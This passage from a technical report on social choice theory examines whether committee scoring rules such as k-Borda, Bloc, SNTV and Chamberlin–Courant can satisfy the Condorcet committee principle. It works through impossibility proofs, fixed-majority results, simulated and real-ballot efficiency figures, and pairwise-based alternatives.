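- Against T plus a and T plus c, it wins by 5 to 4. Against T plus a candidate from the bottom of the ballots, it wins unanimously.
- Any other rival leaves out a member of T and so has at least two members from outside T. The worse of those two is at best second among the candidates outside T. Seven of the nine voters rank b first or second there. For them T plus b is at least as good position by position, and better somewhere, so they prefer it under any responsive extension.

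In the earlier election with seven voters, k-Borda chose another committee over a Gehrlein committee, but no Fishburn committee existed. Here both versions of the principle apply, and every committee scoring rule violates both.

This construction needs at least two losing candidates. If there is only one, a committee is determined by whom it leaves out, and the order of a, b and c has to be reversed. The ballots become 2 bca, 2 abc, 3 cab and 2 cba, with k − 2 shared favourites on top. Candidate b loses to both a and c by 5 to 4, so the Gehrlein committee leaves out b. A committee gets the most points from a voter when it leaves out her last choice. Among the three, a is last on four ballots, second on three and first on two, while b is last on three, second on four and first on two. The committee without a therefore scores at least as well as the committee without b. With one losing candidate,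 the Gehrlein and Fishburn versions are equivalent, so the example applies to both.

### From 81 voters to five

Condorcet found the first example of this kind. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) collects his example and several later ones. In each, candidate *a* is the Condorcet winner, and the last column gives *b*'s total minus *a*'s.

| Voters | Ballots | b's lead over a in points |
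|---|---|---|
| 81 | 30 abc, 29 bac, 10 bca, 10 cab, 1 acb, 1 cba | 8(s1 − s2) |
| 17 | 6 abc, 4 bac, 4 bca, 3 cab | 2s1 − s2 − s3 |
| 11 | 4 abc, 3 bca, 2 bac, 2 cab | s1 − s3 |
| 7 | 3 abc, 2 bca, 1 bac, 1 cab | s2 − s3 |
| 5 | 2 abc, 1 bac, 1 bca, 1 cab | 0 |

Condorcet's example with 81 voters dates from 1785. Fishburn published the profile with seven voters in 1984, and Moulin published the one with 17 in 1988. Moulin suggested that no profile with fewer than 17 voters would make every rule fail under which a first place is worth more than a last place, but Christian Stricker later computed the one with 11, which is the smallest that does.

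Florian Grundbacher observed that a and b tie in the profile with five voters. Each is first twice, second twice and third once, so no scheme of points for positions can separate them, even if it gives a lower position more points than a higher one or uses a second set of points to break ties. All these examples extend to committees in the same way as the nine ballots. Five voters are therefore enough to show that no such scheme satisfies the strict principle, under which the Condorcet winner has to win alone.

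### Merging two groups of voters

So far the points have depended only on positions in the ranking. A total score rule could also give one candidate a bonus, or let the points for a committee depend on how the voter ranked everyone else. Such rules still satisfy reinforcement, which means that if two groups of voters have any winning committees in common, exactly those committees win when the groups vote together.

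If W has the highest total in both groups, its total in the merged electorate is the sum of those two totals. Another committee can equal that sum only if it also had the highest total in both groups. Elkind and colleagues show that committee scoring rules satisfy this condition and that several other multi-winner rules, including the single transferable vote, violate it.

With one seat, reinforcement conflicts with Condorcet's principle, as the same nine ballots show. The first group is the six ballots that form the cycle, and the second is the two abc voters and the remaining bac voter. Some candidate has to win in the first group. Suppose it is a. In the second group a beats b by 2 to 1 and c by 3 to 0, so a must win there too. Reinforcement then requires a to win with all nine voters, but b is the Condorcet winner. If b or c wins in the first group, the same argument works after renaming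 the candidates in the second group to match. Brandt and colleagues give this proof with slightly different labels and credit it to Keyvan Kardel.

The proof carries over to committees under any total score rule. T again goes at the top of every ballot. Suppose that among the six cycle voters, T plus a scores at least as high as T plus b and T plus c. For the other three voters, T plus a is both the Gehrlein and the Fishburn committee, so the principle requires it to score higher than T plus b among them. T plus a therefore outscores T plus b among all nine voters, although T plus b is the committee that their majorities favor. If T plus b scores highest among the six, the same argument works with the last three ballots changed to two bca and one cba. If T plus c does, they become two cab and one acb. Reversing the order of a, b and c on all the ballots covers elections with only one losing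 candidate.

This argument assumes nothing about positions and does not require the rule to treat candidates alike. It does assume that a ballot counts the same in electorates of six, three and nine voters, because it compares all three. The count of positions used only one election, so it also rules out position-based schemes whose points change with the number of voters.

### The older single-seat theorems

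The conflict between reinforcement and Condorcet's principle goes back to *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977). In that paper's version of the principle, a candidate who ties some contests and loses none also counts as a Condorcet winner, and the rule must elect exactly the Condorcet winners whenever there are any. Suppose n voters have no Condorcet winner, the rule elects x, and some y beats x by d votes. Now add n + d voters who rank x first and y second, and n voters who rank y first and x second. Among the new voters x is the only Condorcet winner, so by reinforcement x alone should win when the two groups are merged. But in the merged electorate x and y tie with each other and beat everyone else, so the rule has to elect both.

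This argument depends on an exact tie, which the strict principle would not constrain. Young and Levenglick add a variant that avoids the tie by including the original electorate twice, so that y beats x outright and must win alone. For a cycle of three voters, with n = 3 and d = 1, the variant uses 6 + 7 = 13 voters. The nine-voter proof uses four fewer because it adds only as many newcomers as necessary.

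Brandt and colleagues found that the conflict is unavoidable with eight voters, one fewer than nine, using a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They have a readable proof only for rules that treat all voters alike. They also constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions for three candidates and up to seven voters, but it has to favor some candidates over others. For rules that treat all voters and all candidates alike, the conflict begins at five voters, with the five ballots in the last row of the table above.

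Young had already proved a theorem about reinforcement for one seat in 1975. As Brandt and colleagues state it, a rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike and satisfies the continuity condition described earlier will satisfy reinforcement exactly when it adds up points for positions. The theorem assumes no limit on the number of voters. Without continuity, the only other rules that qualify are those that break ties with further sets of points.

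### Kamwa's theorem for committees

Jimeno, García and Pérez (2011), in *Extensions of the Young and Levenglick result about the inconsistency of Condorcet*, adapted the conflict to rules that choose k winners. Kamwa later stated that every stable rule violates reinforcement, with "stable" referring to weak Gehrlein committees. In the smallest case of Kamwa's proof, five voters fill two seats:

| Group | Ballots | Winning pairs |
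|---|---|---|
| First | abc, acb | {a, b}, {a, c} |
| Second | acb, bac, cba | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| Both together | abc, 2 acb, bac, cba | {a, c} |

In the first group, a beats both rivals while b and c tie, so {a, b} and {a, c} are both weak Gehrlein committees. The second group's majority preferences form a cycle, so it has no weak Gehrlein committee. In the merged electorate, a and c each beat b by 3 to 2, so {a, c} is the strict Gehrlein committee. Reinforcement would require {a, b} to win too.

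The merged electorate has a Gehrlein committee under either definition, but the first group has no strict Gehrlein committee. A rule that satisfies only the strict principle could therefore elect {a, c} alone in the first group and avoid the contradiction.

The argument also has a gap at the second group. The principle requires nothing when majority preferences form a cycle, and the table shows only the outcome under the six rules Kamwa examined. Another stable rule might elect only {b, c} from those ballots. For stable rules in general, Kamwa relies on the single-seat theorems, though his paper is about committees of two or more members.

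With three candidates and two seats, reversing the nine ballots fills both gaps. The cycle consists of two bca, two abc and two cab ballots, and the other group has two cba ballots and one cab ballot. Whatever the rule elects from the cycle, one can rename the candidates so that {b, c} is among the winners. In the other group, c beats a by 3 to 0 and b beats a by 2 to 1, so {b, c} is the strict Gehrlein committee and must win. Reinforcement then requires {b, c} to win with all nine voters, but a and c both beat b by 5 to 4, so the strict Gehrlein committee is {a, c}. The argument doesn't rely on ties and holds however a rule resolves cycles. It covers rules that satisfy only the strict principle and also Kamwa's stable rules, since every stable rule elects the strict Gehrlein committee when there is one.

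### Which properties force a rule to use points?

Skowron and colleagues prove a counterpart of Young's theorem for methods that rank all committees of a given size from best to worst. Such a method is a committee scoring rule if and only if it satisfies symmetry, consistency, continuity and committee dominance. The first three properties also characterise the methods of comparing committees in pairs described earlier. Committee dominance forbids ranking a committee below one that it dominates for every voter.

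This theorem and the nine ballots together show that no method of ranking committees, whether or not it uses points, can have all four properties and always put the Gehrlein committee alone at the top. The same holds for the Fishburn committee if preferences are responsive.

Young's technique does not extend to committees. Renaming candidates can turn any pair of candidates into any other pair, so a symmetric rule has to treat all pairs alike. Renaming can't do the same for pairs of committees, because two committees may share many members or none. Skowron and colleagues therefore start with committees that differ in one member, which resembles the single-seat problem. They then compare committees with less in common through a third committee that overlaps more with each of them.

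For methods that produce rankings, consistency is a much stronger condition than reinforcement. It applies whenever two groups of voters agree about a single pair of committees, whereas reinforcement applies only when they agree on a complete ranking. The difference matters because John Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement and also respects pairwise majorities.

Kemeny's rule gives points to rankings of the candidates. Each ballot gives a ranking one point for every pair of candidates that both put in the same order, and the ranking with the most points wins. Young and Levenglick show that this is the only rule that satisfies reinforcement for rankings, their version of Condorcet's principle, and equal treatment of candidates. Of the nine voters, the six in the cycle produce a three-way tie between acb, cba and bac, while the other three produce abc. The two groups have no winning ranking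 in common, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't restrict the result when they are combined. All nine voters together produce bac, which ranks the Condorcet winner first.

Kemeny's rule adds up points from each ballot but avoids the impossibility because it scores rankings rather than committees. Suppose the rule elects the top k candidates of the winning ranking, and a Gehrlein committee W exists. Any ranking that does not put W's members on top would score higher if they were moved there, with the order within W and among the outsiders unchanged. The move only reverses pairs in which an outsider was ranked above a member, and a majority prefers the member in each of these pairs. So W's members occupy the top k places of every winning ranking, and the rule elects W.

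### Totals that count contests

A rule can also satisfy the principle by adding up pairwise wins instead of points from individual ballots. Copeland's rule decides each contest between two candidates by majority and counts each candidate's wins. With m candidates and k seats, it can be used to elect the k candidates with the most wins. Each member of a Gehrlein committee beats all m − k outsiders and so has at least m − k wins. Each outsider loses to all k members and so has at most m − k − 1 wins, which makes the Gehrlein committee the only winner. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017) lists a version of this rule among those that always elect the Gehrlein committee and are fast to compute.

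These totals do not add up across groups of voters. Among the six voters in the cycle, each candidate wins one contest. Among the other three voters, a wins two, b wins one and c wins none. The sums put a first with three wins, but in the merged electorate b wins two contests and a only one. This is because b's margin over a in the first group is larger than a's margin over b in the second, and win counts leave out margins. Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Committee Scoring Rules*, accordingly name rules that satisfy Gehrlein's condition among those that are not committee scoring rules.

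### Elections without cycles among the voters

In all the proofs above, each of a, b and c is ranked last of the three by some voter. That is impossible if preferences are single-peaked, because the middle candidate of any three is never ranked last. So the impossibility result does not directly apply when voters and candidates can be arranged along a line.

With one seat, this restriction helps very little. Let b stand between a and c, and let first, second and third place be worth 1, s and 0 points. Consider two elections with 2t + 1 voters:

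- If t + 1 voters cast the ballot abc and t cast bca, a is the Condorcet winner. Candidate a gets t + 1 points and b gets t + (t + 1)s, so s must be less than 1/(t + 1).
- If t voters cast abc, t cast cba and one casts bac, b is the Condorcet winner. Candidate b gets 1 + 2ts points and a gets t + s, so s must be greater than (t − 1)/(2t − 1).

With three voters, any s between 0 and 1/2 meets both conditions. With seven, no s does, because it would have to be both below 1/4 and above 2/5. According to *Condorcet consistent scoring rules and single-peakedness*, suitable points exist for three candidates only with three or five voters, and for four or more candidates only with three voters. With three candidates and five voters, both limits are 1/3, but s = 1/3 does not satisfy the strict principle because the Condorcet winner only ties for first place in both elections.

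With more seats, single-peaked preferences can make a difference. If at least half the candidates win seats, Bloc always elects the Gehrlein committee when there is one, however many people vote. With the candidates numbered 1 to m along the line, each voter's top k are consecutive. When m is at most 2k, they include exactly one of candidates 1 and k + 1, exactly one of 2 and k + 2, and so on, as well as every candidate outside these pairs. So in each pair, the candidate a majority prefers is in the top k of more voters than the other.

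As shown earlier, a Gehrlein committee also consists of k neighbours, so it contains one candidate from each pair. This member beats the other candidate in the pair, who is an outsider. Every voter has exactly one of the two in their top k, so the member gets Bloc points from more than half the voters and the outsider from fewer than half. Candidates who are not in any pair get a point from every voter and are all on the committee. Every member therefore has more points than every outsider.

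For example, suppose three voters rank the candidates abcd, two rank them bcda and two rank them dcba. With two seats, Bloc elects b and c, who have five and four points, compared with three for a and two for d. Both b and c beat a and d in pairwise contests. With one seat, Bloc is plurality voting, and on the same ballots it elects a, who has three first places but loses to every other candidate by 4 to 3.

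## How close do scoring rules come to satisfying it?

No committee scoring rule always elects the Gehrlein committee, but some, including Bloc, are guaranteed to elect it when a single majority supports every member. k-Borda lacks this guarantee, but on average it elects the Gehrlein committee more often than Bloc does.

### When one majority backs the whole committee

In 1993, Bernard Debord proposed a weaker requirement called fixed majority. If more than half of the voters rank the same k candidates above all others, in whatever order, those k candidates must form the only winning committee.

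Such a committee is always a Gehrlein committee, because the same voters give each member a majority over each outsider. If preferences are responsive, it is also the Fishburn committee, because more than half of the voters like it best. A rule that satisfies either version of the Condorcet committee principle therefore satisfies fixed majority. The reverse is not true. In the first election with 22 voters, {b, c} is the Gehrlein committee, but only eight voters rank b and c as their top two.

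Bloc satisfies fixed majority because each voter in the majority gives a point to every member of the committee and none to anyone else. Every member then gets points from more than half of the voters, while every outsider gets points from fewer than half.

An example with three voters shows that k-Borda, SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant, the other three rules in the report's opening section, fail fixed majority. Suppose there are two seats, two voters rank the candidates abcd, and one ranks them cadb. Fixed majority requires {a, b}, which Bloc elects. Under k-Borda, a gets 8 points, c gets 5 and b gets 4, so {a, c} wins. SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant also elect {a, c}.

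### Which scoring rules satisfy fixed majority?

With one seat, fixed majority requires that a candidate ranked first by more than half the voters wins, and plurality is the only scoring rule that guarantees this. In *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) look for scoring rules that satisfy fixed majority with more seats, assuming at least twice as many candidates as seats. They first show that under any such rule, the points a ballot gives a committee depend only on how many of its members the voter ranks in her top k, where k is the number of seats.

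The case of four candidates and two seats shows why. Let t + 1 voters rank the candidates abcd and t voters rank them cadb, and write f(i, j) for the points a ballot gives to a pair in positions i and j. The total for {a, b} minus the total for {a, c} is

f(1, 2) − f(1, 3) − t·[f(1, 3) − f(2, 4)].

If f(1, 3) were larger than f(2, 4), this expression would become negative for large t, even though {a, b} has a fixed majority. But f(1, 3) can't be smaller either, because first and third are better positions than second and fourth, so the two values must be equal. The position pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3) lie between (1, 3) and (2, 4), so all four ways of having exactly one member in the top two earn the same number of points.

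Rules of this kind treat each ranking as an approval ballot for the voter's top k candidates and then apply Thiele weights. Let g(p) be the points for a committee with p members in the voter's top k, with g(0) = 0. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies fixed majority exactly when g is not constant and

g(k) − g(k − j) ≥ g(i + j) − g(i)

for all i and j with i + j at most k. In terms of weights, the last j weights must add up to at least as much as any other j consecutive weights.

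To see why, suppose a rival committee replaces j members of the majority's committee. Each majority voter has all k of her top candidates on the majority's committee but only k − j of them on the rival, so the rival scores lower on her ballot by the left-hand side of the inequality. On any other ballot, the rival can score higher by at most the right-hand side for some i. Since the majority has more voters, the rival's total score is lower. If the inequality fails for some i and j, the majority's committee can lose when its majority is a single vote and the electorate is large enough.

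The condition holds whenever g is convex, meaning that each further member adds at least as much as the one before. But it also allows some sequences of weights that decrease at some point. With three seats, it requires only that the third weight be positive and at least as large as each of the other two, so weights of 2, 1 and 2 satisfy it.

Bloc, which uses equal weights, satisfies the fixed-majority criterion. So does the Perfectionist rule, which gives a committee one point from each voter whose top k are exactly its members, and nothing otherwise. Rules whose weights fall from one member to the next, such as the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant applied to each voter's top k, always fail. Suppose a committee of two is being elected, and two voters rank the candidates abcd while one ranks them cdab. {a, b} has a fixed majority, since it is the top two of two of the three voters.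 Under this version of Chamberlin–Courant, however, it gets two points and {a, c} gets three.

Passing this test does little to recommend the Perfectionist rule. *Multi-winner rules analogous to the Plurality rule* (Gassi and Steffen, 2024) compares it with Bloc in a two-seat election with the ballots abcde, bcade, cbdae, adbce and aecbd. Bloc elects {a, b}, which is the Gehrlein committee. The Perfectionist rule elects {b, c}, the only pair that two voters have as their top two, and leaves out candidate a, whom three of the five voters rank first.

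### Larger majorities

Rules that fail fixed majority may still satisfy a version that requires a larger majority. Gassi and Kamwa (2024), in *q-fixed majority efficiency of committee scoring rules*, replace "more than half" with a share q of the voters, between one half and all. A rule satisfies q-fixed majority if, whenever a share q of the voters have the same k candidates as their top k, it elects the committee of those candidates and no other.

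They find the exact threshold for weakly separable rules, which score each candidate separately by position and seat the k highest scorers. ("Weakly" means that the points may depend on the number of seats, as they do under Bloc.) If position i earns s_i points, the rule satisfies q-fixed majority exactly when

q > (s_1 − s_m) / [(s_1 − s_m) + (s_k − s_(k+1))].

The formula describes the worst case for one member of the committee. Every supporter of the committee ranks that member in position k and the same outsider just below, giving the member a lead of only s_k − s_(k+1). Every other voter ranks the outsider first and the member last, giving the outsider a lead of s_1 − s_m.

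- Under Bloc, both leads are one point, so any share above one half is enough.
- Under k-Borda, the leads are 1 and m − 1 points, so the share must exceed (m − 1)/m. With ten candidates, this is more than 90% of the voters.
- Under SNTV with two or more seats, the supporters' lead is zero, and even unanimity is not enough. If everyone ranks the candidates abcd, then b, c and d all have no first places and tie for the second seat.

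The threshold can be as low as one half only if the drop in points from position k to position k + 1 equals the whole difference in points between first and last place. Bloc is therefore the only weakly separable rule that satisfies q-fixed majority for every q above one half.

### How often do the rules elect the Gehrlein committee?

In *Multi-winner scoring election methods*, Diss and Doghmi (2016) compare rules by their Condorcet committee efficiency, the probability that a rule elects the Gehrlein committee given that one exists, rather than by whether the rule always elects it. They computed this probability for k-Borda, Bloc and SNTV, and Diss and colleagues later added Chamberlin–Courant.

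These probabilities depend on a model of how people vote. Both papers use the impartial anonymous culture, in which every possible set of vote totals for the rankings is equally likely. They also assume a very large electorate, so that only vote shares matter and ties can be ignored. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, and the possible vote shares of these rankings form a geometric region. The probability that a rule succeeds is the ratio of two volumes within this region. Diss and colleagues computed this ratio exactly for three and four candidates. For five and six, they estimated the probability using simulations with 100,000 voters and a million draws.

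| Candidates | Seats | k-Borda | Bloc | Chamberlin–Courant | SNTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 87.06% | 74.26% | 87.06% | 74.26% |
| 4 | 2 | 85.98% | 74.68% | 56.42% | 54.27% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.06% | 74.26% | 55.16% | 55.16% |
| 6 | 1 | 84.57% | 52.07% | 84.57% | 52.07% |
| 6 | 2 | 82.34% | 53.86% | 51.82% | 36.38% |
| 6 | 3 | 81.72% | 57.15% | 37.57% | 33.80% |
| 6 | 4 | 83.72% | 53.30% | 35.74% | 33.22% |
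| 6 | 5 | 84.77% | 51.83% | 47.01% | 47.01% |

k-Borda loses little as the number of candidates grows, while Bloc drops from about three quarters to little more than half. Even the low figures are far better than chance. With six candidates and three seats there are 20 committees, so a random choice would find the right one 5% of the time.

For k-Borda and Bloc, the figures for k seats and m − k seats are the same, apart from simulation error. Reversing every ballot turns the outsiders into the Gehrlein committee and also reverses the order of the Borda scores, so k-Borda elects the right k candidates on the original ballots exactly when it elects the right m − k on the reversed ones. The same holds for Bloc, because a candidate is among the top m − k on a reversed ballot exactly when she was not among the top k on the original. Under the model, a set of ballots and its reversal are equally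 likely, so the efficiencies are equal.

Reversal turns SNTV into a different rule, which elects the candidates with the fewest last places. SNTV with k seats is therefore as efficient as that rule with m − k seats. Chamberlin–Courant isn't symmetric either. It is Borda's rule when there is one seat, but it is equivalent to SNTV when there is only one losing candidate, because each voter's first choice then represents her unless that candidate loses.

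The symmetry can also be used to check the simulations. With six candidates, k-Borda should have the same efficiency for two seats as for four, but the simulated figures differ by 1.38 percentage points. Diss and colleagues treat this difference as the maximum error of their method. It is larger than chance should produce in a million draws, so the decimals for six candidates mean little, but the gaps between the rules are mostly much larger than this error.

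A rule that misses the Gehrlein committee may still get most of its members right. With six candidates and three seats, Diss and colleagues also report how often each rule seats the Condorcet winner, if there is one, and how often it seats a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to all others:

| Rule | Seats the Condorcet winner | Seats the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 99.94% | 0.03% |
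| Bloc | 97.09% | 2.54% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 91.75% | 9.46% |
| SNTV | 87.63% | 13.79% |

Bloc's failures therefore mostly involve the candidates in the middle. SNTV gives a seat to the Condorcet loser in about one election in seven.

### What the probability model assumes

With two candidates and 100 voters, the impartial anonymous culture makes a 90–10 result as likely as a 50–50 result. If each voter instead tossed a coin, a 90–10 result would practically never happen. The model therefore seems to allow for lopsided elections, but this feature fades quickly as candidates are added. The share of voters who prefer x to y is the sum of the shares of half of all the rankings, and its standard deviation works out as

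1 / (2·√(m! + 1)).

This is 29 percentage points for two candidates, 10 for four and 1.9 for six. With six candidates, most head-to-head contests therefore end between 48–52 and 52–48. The efficiencies for six candidates describe electorates that are almost evenly divided about every pair of candidates, with no parties and no widely admired or disliked candidates. Voters also rank every candidate sincerely. The figures help compare rules under identical conditions, but they don't predict how often a rule would succeed in a town council election.

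Bloc's guarantee also rarely applies under the model. With four candidates and two seats, a given pair occupies the top two places in four of the 24 rankings. Those four rankings together receive more than half of the votes with probability 1/4,096. There are six pairs, so a fixed majority exists in about 0.15% of elections. With six candidates and three seats, a fixed majority almost never exists.

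### Bloc's guarantee and k-Borda's average

k-Borda's high efficiency has a simple explanation, because Borda scores count votes in pairwise contests and the members of a Gehrlein committee win all their contests with outsiders. With n voters, each contest between two members contributes n votes to the members' combined score, and each contest with an outsider contributes more than n/2. The average score of a member is therefore more than

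(k − 1)·n/2 + (m − k)·n/2 = (m − 1)·n/2,

which is the average score of all candidates. Members always score above average as a group and outsiders below. k-Borda fails only if the scores within the groups are so uneven that the weakest member does no better than the strongest outsider. If exactly half of the candidates win seats, it can never elect all the outsiders in place of the Gehrlein committee.

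Bloc can do exactly that, even with five voters and two seats:

| Ballot | Gets points under Bloc |
|---|---|
| acbd | a, c |
| adbc | a, d |
| bcad | b, c |
| bdac | b, d |
| cdab | c, d |

Candidates a and b each beat c and d by 3 to 2, so {a, b} is the Gehrlein committee. It is also the Fishburn committee if preferences are responsive, since the first four voters all prefer it to {c, d}. However, Bloc elects {c, d}, because c and d have three points each, while a and b have two. The first four voters all rank one of a and b first and the other third, but Bloc scores first place the same as second and third place the same as fourth. k-Borda scores each place differently and elects {a, b}, with 9 points for a and 8 for b, against 7 for c and 6 for d.

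In the earlier election with two abcd voters and one cadb voter, by contrast, Bloc elected the majority's committee, while k-Borda replaced b with c because the cadb voter ranked c first and b last. Bloc lets each voter give a candidate at most one point, which protects a united majority from such a ballot. But it also discards most of the information about pairwise contests, which is needed to find a Gehrlein committee supported by different majorities.

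### Other models and real ballots

In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) test the same rules on a wider range of preferences. They simulate elections with 50 voters and five to seven candidates under 16 models, including single-peaked preferences, voters who prefer nearby candidates in a space of several dimensions, and voters who all agree. They also use complete rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of real preference data, which provides 15 sets of ballots with five candidates, 19 with six and 22 with seven.

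Their results are violation rates, averaged over every possible number of seats. The table gives the percentage of all elections in which a Gehrlein committee existed and the rule did not elect it:

| Rule | Models, 7 candidates | Real ballots, 5 candidates | Real ballots, 6 candidates | Real ballots, 7 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Borda | 12.5% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| Bloc | 25.4% | 10.7% | 20.0% | 14.4% |
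| SNTV | 61.9% | 33.9% | 31.1% | 59.8% |
| Chamberlin–Courant (top-k version) | 75.6% | 44.6% | 51.1% | 67.4% |

These rates are shares of all elections, including those without a Gehrlein committee, so subtracting them from 100% does not give the efficiency. But Caiata and colleagues also report that choosing the committee with the most violations overall violates the principle in 91.9% of the simulated elections with seven candidates, so at least that share must have had a Gehrlein committee. k-Borda therefore elected the Gehrlein committee in 86% to 88% of the elections that had one, and Bloc in 72% to 75%.

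Bloc thus does much better than under the impartial anonymous culture, where it managed little more than half with only six candidates. The likely reason is that voters in most of these models resemble one another more, so the same people tend to support all the members of a Gehrlein committee. A fixed majority existed in at least 17.5% of the simulated elections. k-Borda violated it in 1.1% of all elections, which is at most about 6% of those where it applied. (The averages depend on the choice of models. A different mix would give different figures.)

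The violation rates for Chamberlin–Courant partly reflect how Caiata and colleagues break ties. Many committees tie under the top-k version, and the order of the candidates' labels decides between them. If ties instead go to the committee that gives more voters a second approved winner, the violation rate in the simulations falls from 75.6% to 44.0%.

On the real ballots, k-Borda again has the lowest violation rate of the four rules, but its lead over Bloc nearly disappears with seven candidates. The 22 sets of seven-candidate ballots and six possible numbers of seats make 132 cases, and the rates correspond to 18 violations by k-Borda and 19 by Bloc. These counts are too small to show which rule is better in practice.

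Caiata and colleagues also used a computer search to look for better points to assign to each position, judging them by thirteen conditions, only one of which was the Condorcet committee principle. For seven candidates and three seats, the search produced 1, 0.77, 0.71, 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0. These points fall with each position, as under k-Borda, but drop sharply after third place, as under Bloc. The average violation rate was 1.8%, compared with 2.2% for k-Borda, so a compromise between k-Borda and Bloc seems to help slightly.

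A much larger collection of real ballots comes from Scottish local elections, which use the single transferable vote. *A Comparison of Sequential Ranked-Choice Voting and Single Transferable Vote* (2023) finds a Gehrlein committee of the right size in 1,052 of 1,070 multi-seat elections, or 98.3%. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) finds one in all but 18 of 1,049 elections. Both rates are far above the 73.6% that Gehrlein's simulations gave for four candidates and two seats. According to *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections from Scotland* (2023), the absence of such a committee suggests a very close contest.

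*Proportionality in Practice* (2025), however, reports that 58% of about 5.5 million Scottish ballots rank fewer candidates than there are seats, and only 13% are complete. Anyone applying k-Borda or Bloc to these ballots has to decide how many points an unranked candidate receives, and the winners may depend on that choice. Short ballots also limit where Bloc's guarantee can apply, because a voter who ranks fewer than k candidates cannot place a whole committee above everyone else. A ward where 58% of voters do this has no fixed majority, even if it has a Gehrlein committee.

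## Which rules do satisfy the principle, and what do they give up?

A rule for ranked ballots can satisfy the Condorcet committee principle if it first adds up the votes in each contest between two candidates, then scores committees from those totals. Such rules are easy to find. If preferences are responsive, a rule that always elects the Gehrlein committee also satisfies the Fishburn version. The drawbacks of these rules appear mostly in elections with no Gehrlein committee or with tied contests.

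### Two scores from the pairwise table

Kamwa describes two rules that Coelho proposed in 2004. Both judge a committee only by its contests with outsiders.

The first rule elects the committee with the fewest external defeats, which are contests that a member loses to an outsider. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* instead counts the contests that members win or tie, and elects the committee with the most. Both counts elect the same committees, because every committee has k(m − k) contests with outsiders. A Gehrlein committee wins all of these contests, and any other committee of its size loses at least one.

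The second rule is based on the size of the external opposition. In the version in *Extensions of the Simpson voting rule to the committee selection setting* (Bubboloni, Diss and Gori, 2020), a committee's score is the smallest number of votes that any member gets against any outsider, and the committee with the highest score wins. With n voters, a Gehrlein committee scores more than n/2. Any other committee scores less than n/2 because it includes someone who loses to an outsider.

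The two rules can differ when there is no Gehrlein committee. Bubboloni and colleagues give a profile with nine voters, who fill two seats:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | acbd |
| 1 | adcb |
| 2 | badc |
| 2 | cabd |
| 1 | cbad |
| 1 | dbac |
| 1 | dcab |

The pairwise counts are:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| b | 4 | – | 3 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 6 | – | 4 |
| d | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |

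Candidate a beats everyone. The other three form a cycle, in which b beats d, d beats c and c beats b, so any pair leaves out someone who beats one of its members. The two scores are:

| Committee | Contests won against outsiders | Weakest support |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| {a, c} | 3 of 4 | 4 |
| {a, d} | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| {b, c} | 1 of 4 | 4 |
| {b, d} | 1 of 4 | 2 |
| {c, d} | 1 of 4 | 2 |

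Counting defeats gives a three-way tie between the pairs that include a. Under this rule, c's narrow loss to d (4 to 5) counts the same as b's clear loss to c (3 to 6). The opposition rule distinguishes these losses but doesn't account for how many there are, so {b, c}, which loses three contests by one vote each, ties with {a, c}, which loses only one.

### Scoring candidates instead of committees

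As shown earlier, electing the k candidates with the most pairwise wins (Copeland's rule) also satisfies the principle. When no contest is tied, this is the same rule as counting external defeats. Each of the k(k − 1)/2 contests within a committee of size k gives one member a win, so the committee's total wins equal its wins against outsiders plus a constant. With the nine voters, a has three wins and the others have one each, which gives the same three-way tie.

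The opposition score has no such shortcut. With one seat, it is Simpson's rule, which elects the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best. Taking the k candidates with the highest Simpson scores fails the principle, and Bubboloni and colleagues show that this can happen even when all voters agree. If everyone ranks a first, b second and c third, both b and c have a Simpson score of 0, because nobody prefers either to a. For two seats, {a, b} and {a, c} then tie, even though everyone prefers b to c.

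Choosing the candidates with the highest Simpson scores can also elect the wrong committee. If two voters rank the candidates abc and one ranks them cab, {a, b} is the Gehrlein committee. But the Simpson scores are 2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, so {a, c} wins. Candidate b scores 0 only because every voter prefers a, the other member of the Gehrlein committee. Copeland's rule also counts contests between members, but losing one means only one fewer win for a candidate, while a Simpson score can depend entirely on one such contest.

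### How far is a committee from qualifying?

Another approach is to ask how much would have to change before a committee qualified. Ratliff (2003), in *Some startling inconsistencies when electing committees*, adapted two single-winner methods in this way. Dodgson's method counts how many times voters would have to swap neighbouring candidates on their ballots. Kemeny's becomes a sum of margins: for every contest that a member loses to an outsider, add the number of votes by which the member loses. Kamwa added a version of Young's method, which counts how many voters one would have to remove, and a rule that counts how many candidates one would have to remove. (The last number is simply the number of outsiders who beat at least one member.)

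In Kamwa's versions, a committee qualifies once no outsider beats a member, so ties are allowed. A Gehrlein committee needs no changes, and no other committee of its size can say the same. For the nine voters, the numbers are:

| Committee | Swaps (Dodgson) | Sum of losing margins (Kemeny) | Voters removed (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {a, d} | 2 | 3 | 3 |
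| {b, c} | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| {b, d} | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| {c, d} | 6 | 9 | 5 |

The Dodgson and Kemeny versions both elect {a, c}. Under the Young version, {a, c} and {b, c} tie. Removing just the adcb voter turns all three of {b, c}'s defeats into ties, because that voter ranks a above b and c, and d above c.

A swap moves one vote from one candidate to the other in a single contest, so it reduces a losing margin by two. With an odd number of voters, reversing a defeat by one vote takes one swap, and reversing a defeat by seven votes takes at least four. The Dodgson version therefore penalizes a committee with many narrow defeats more heavily than the Kemeny version does.

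### Elections without a Gehrlein committee

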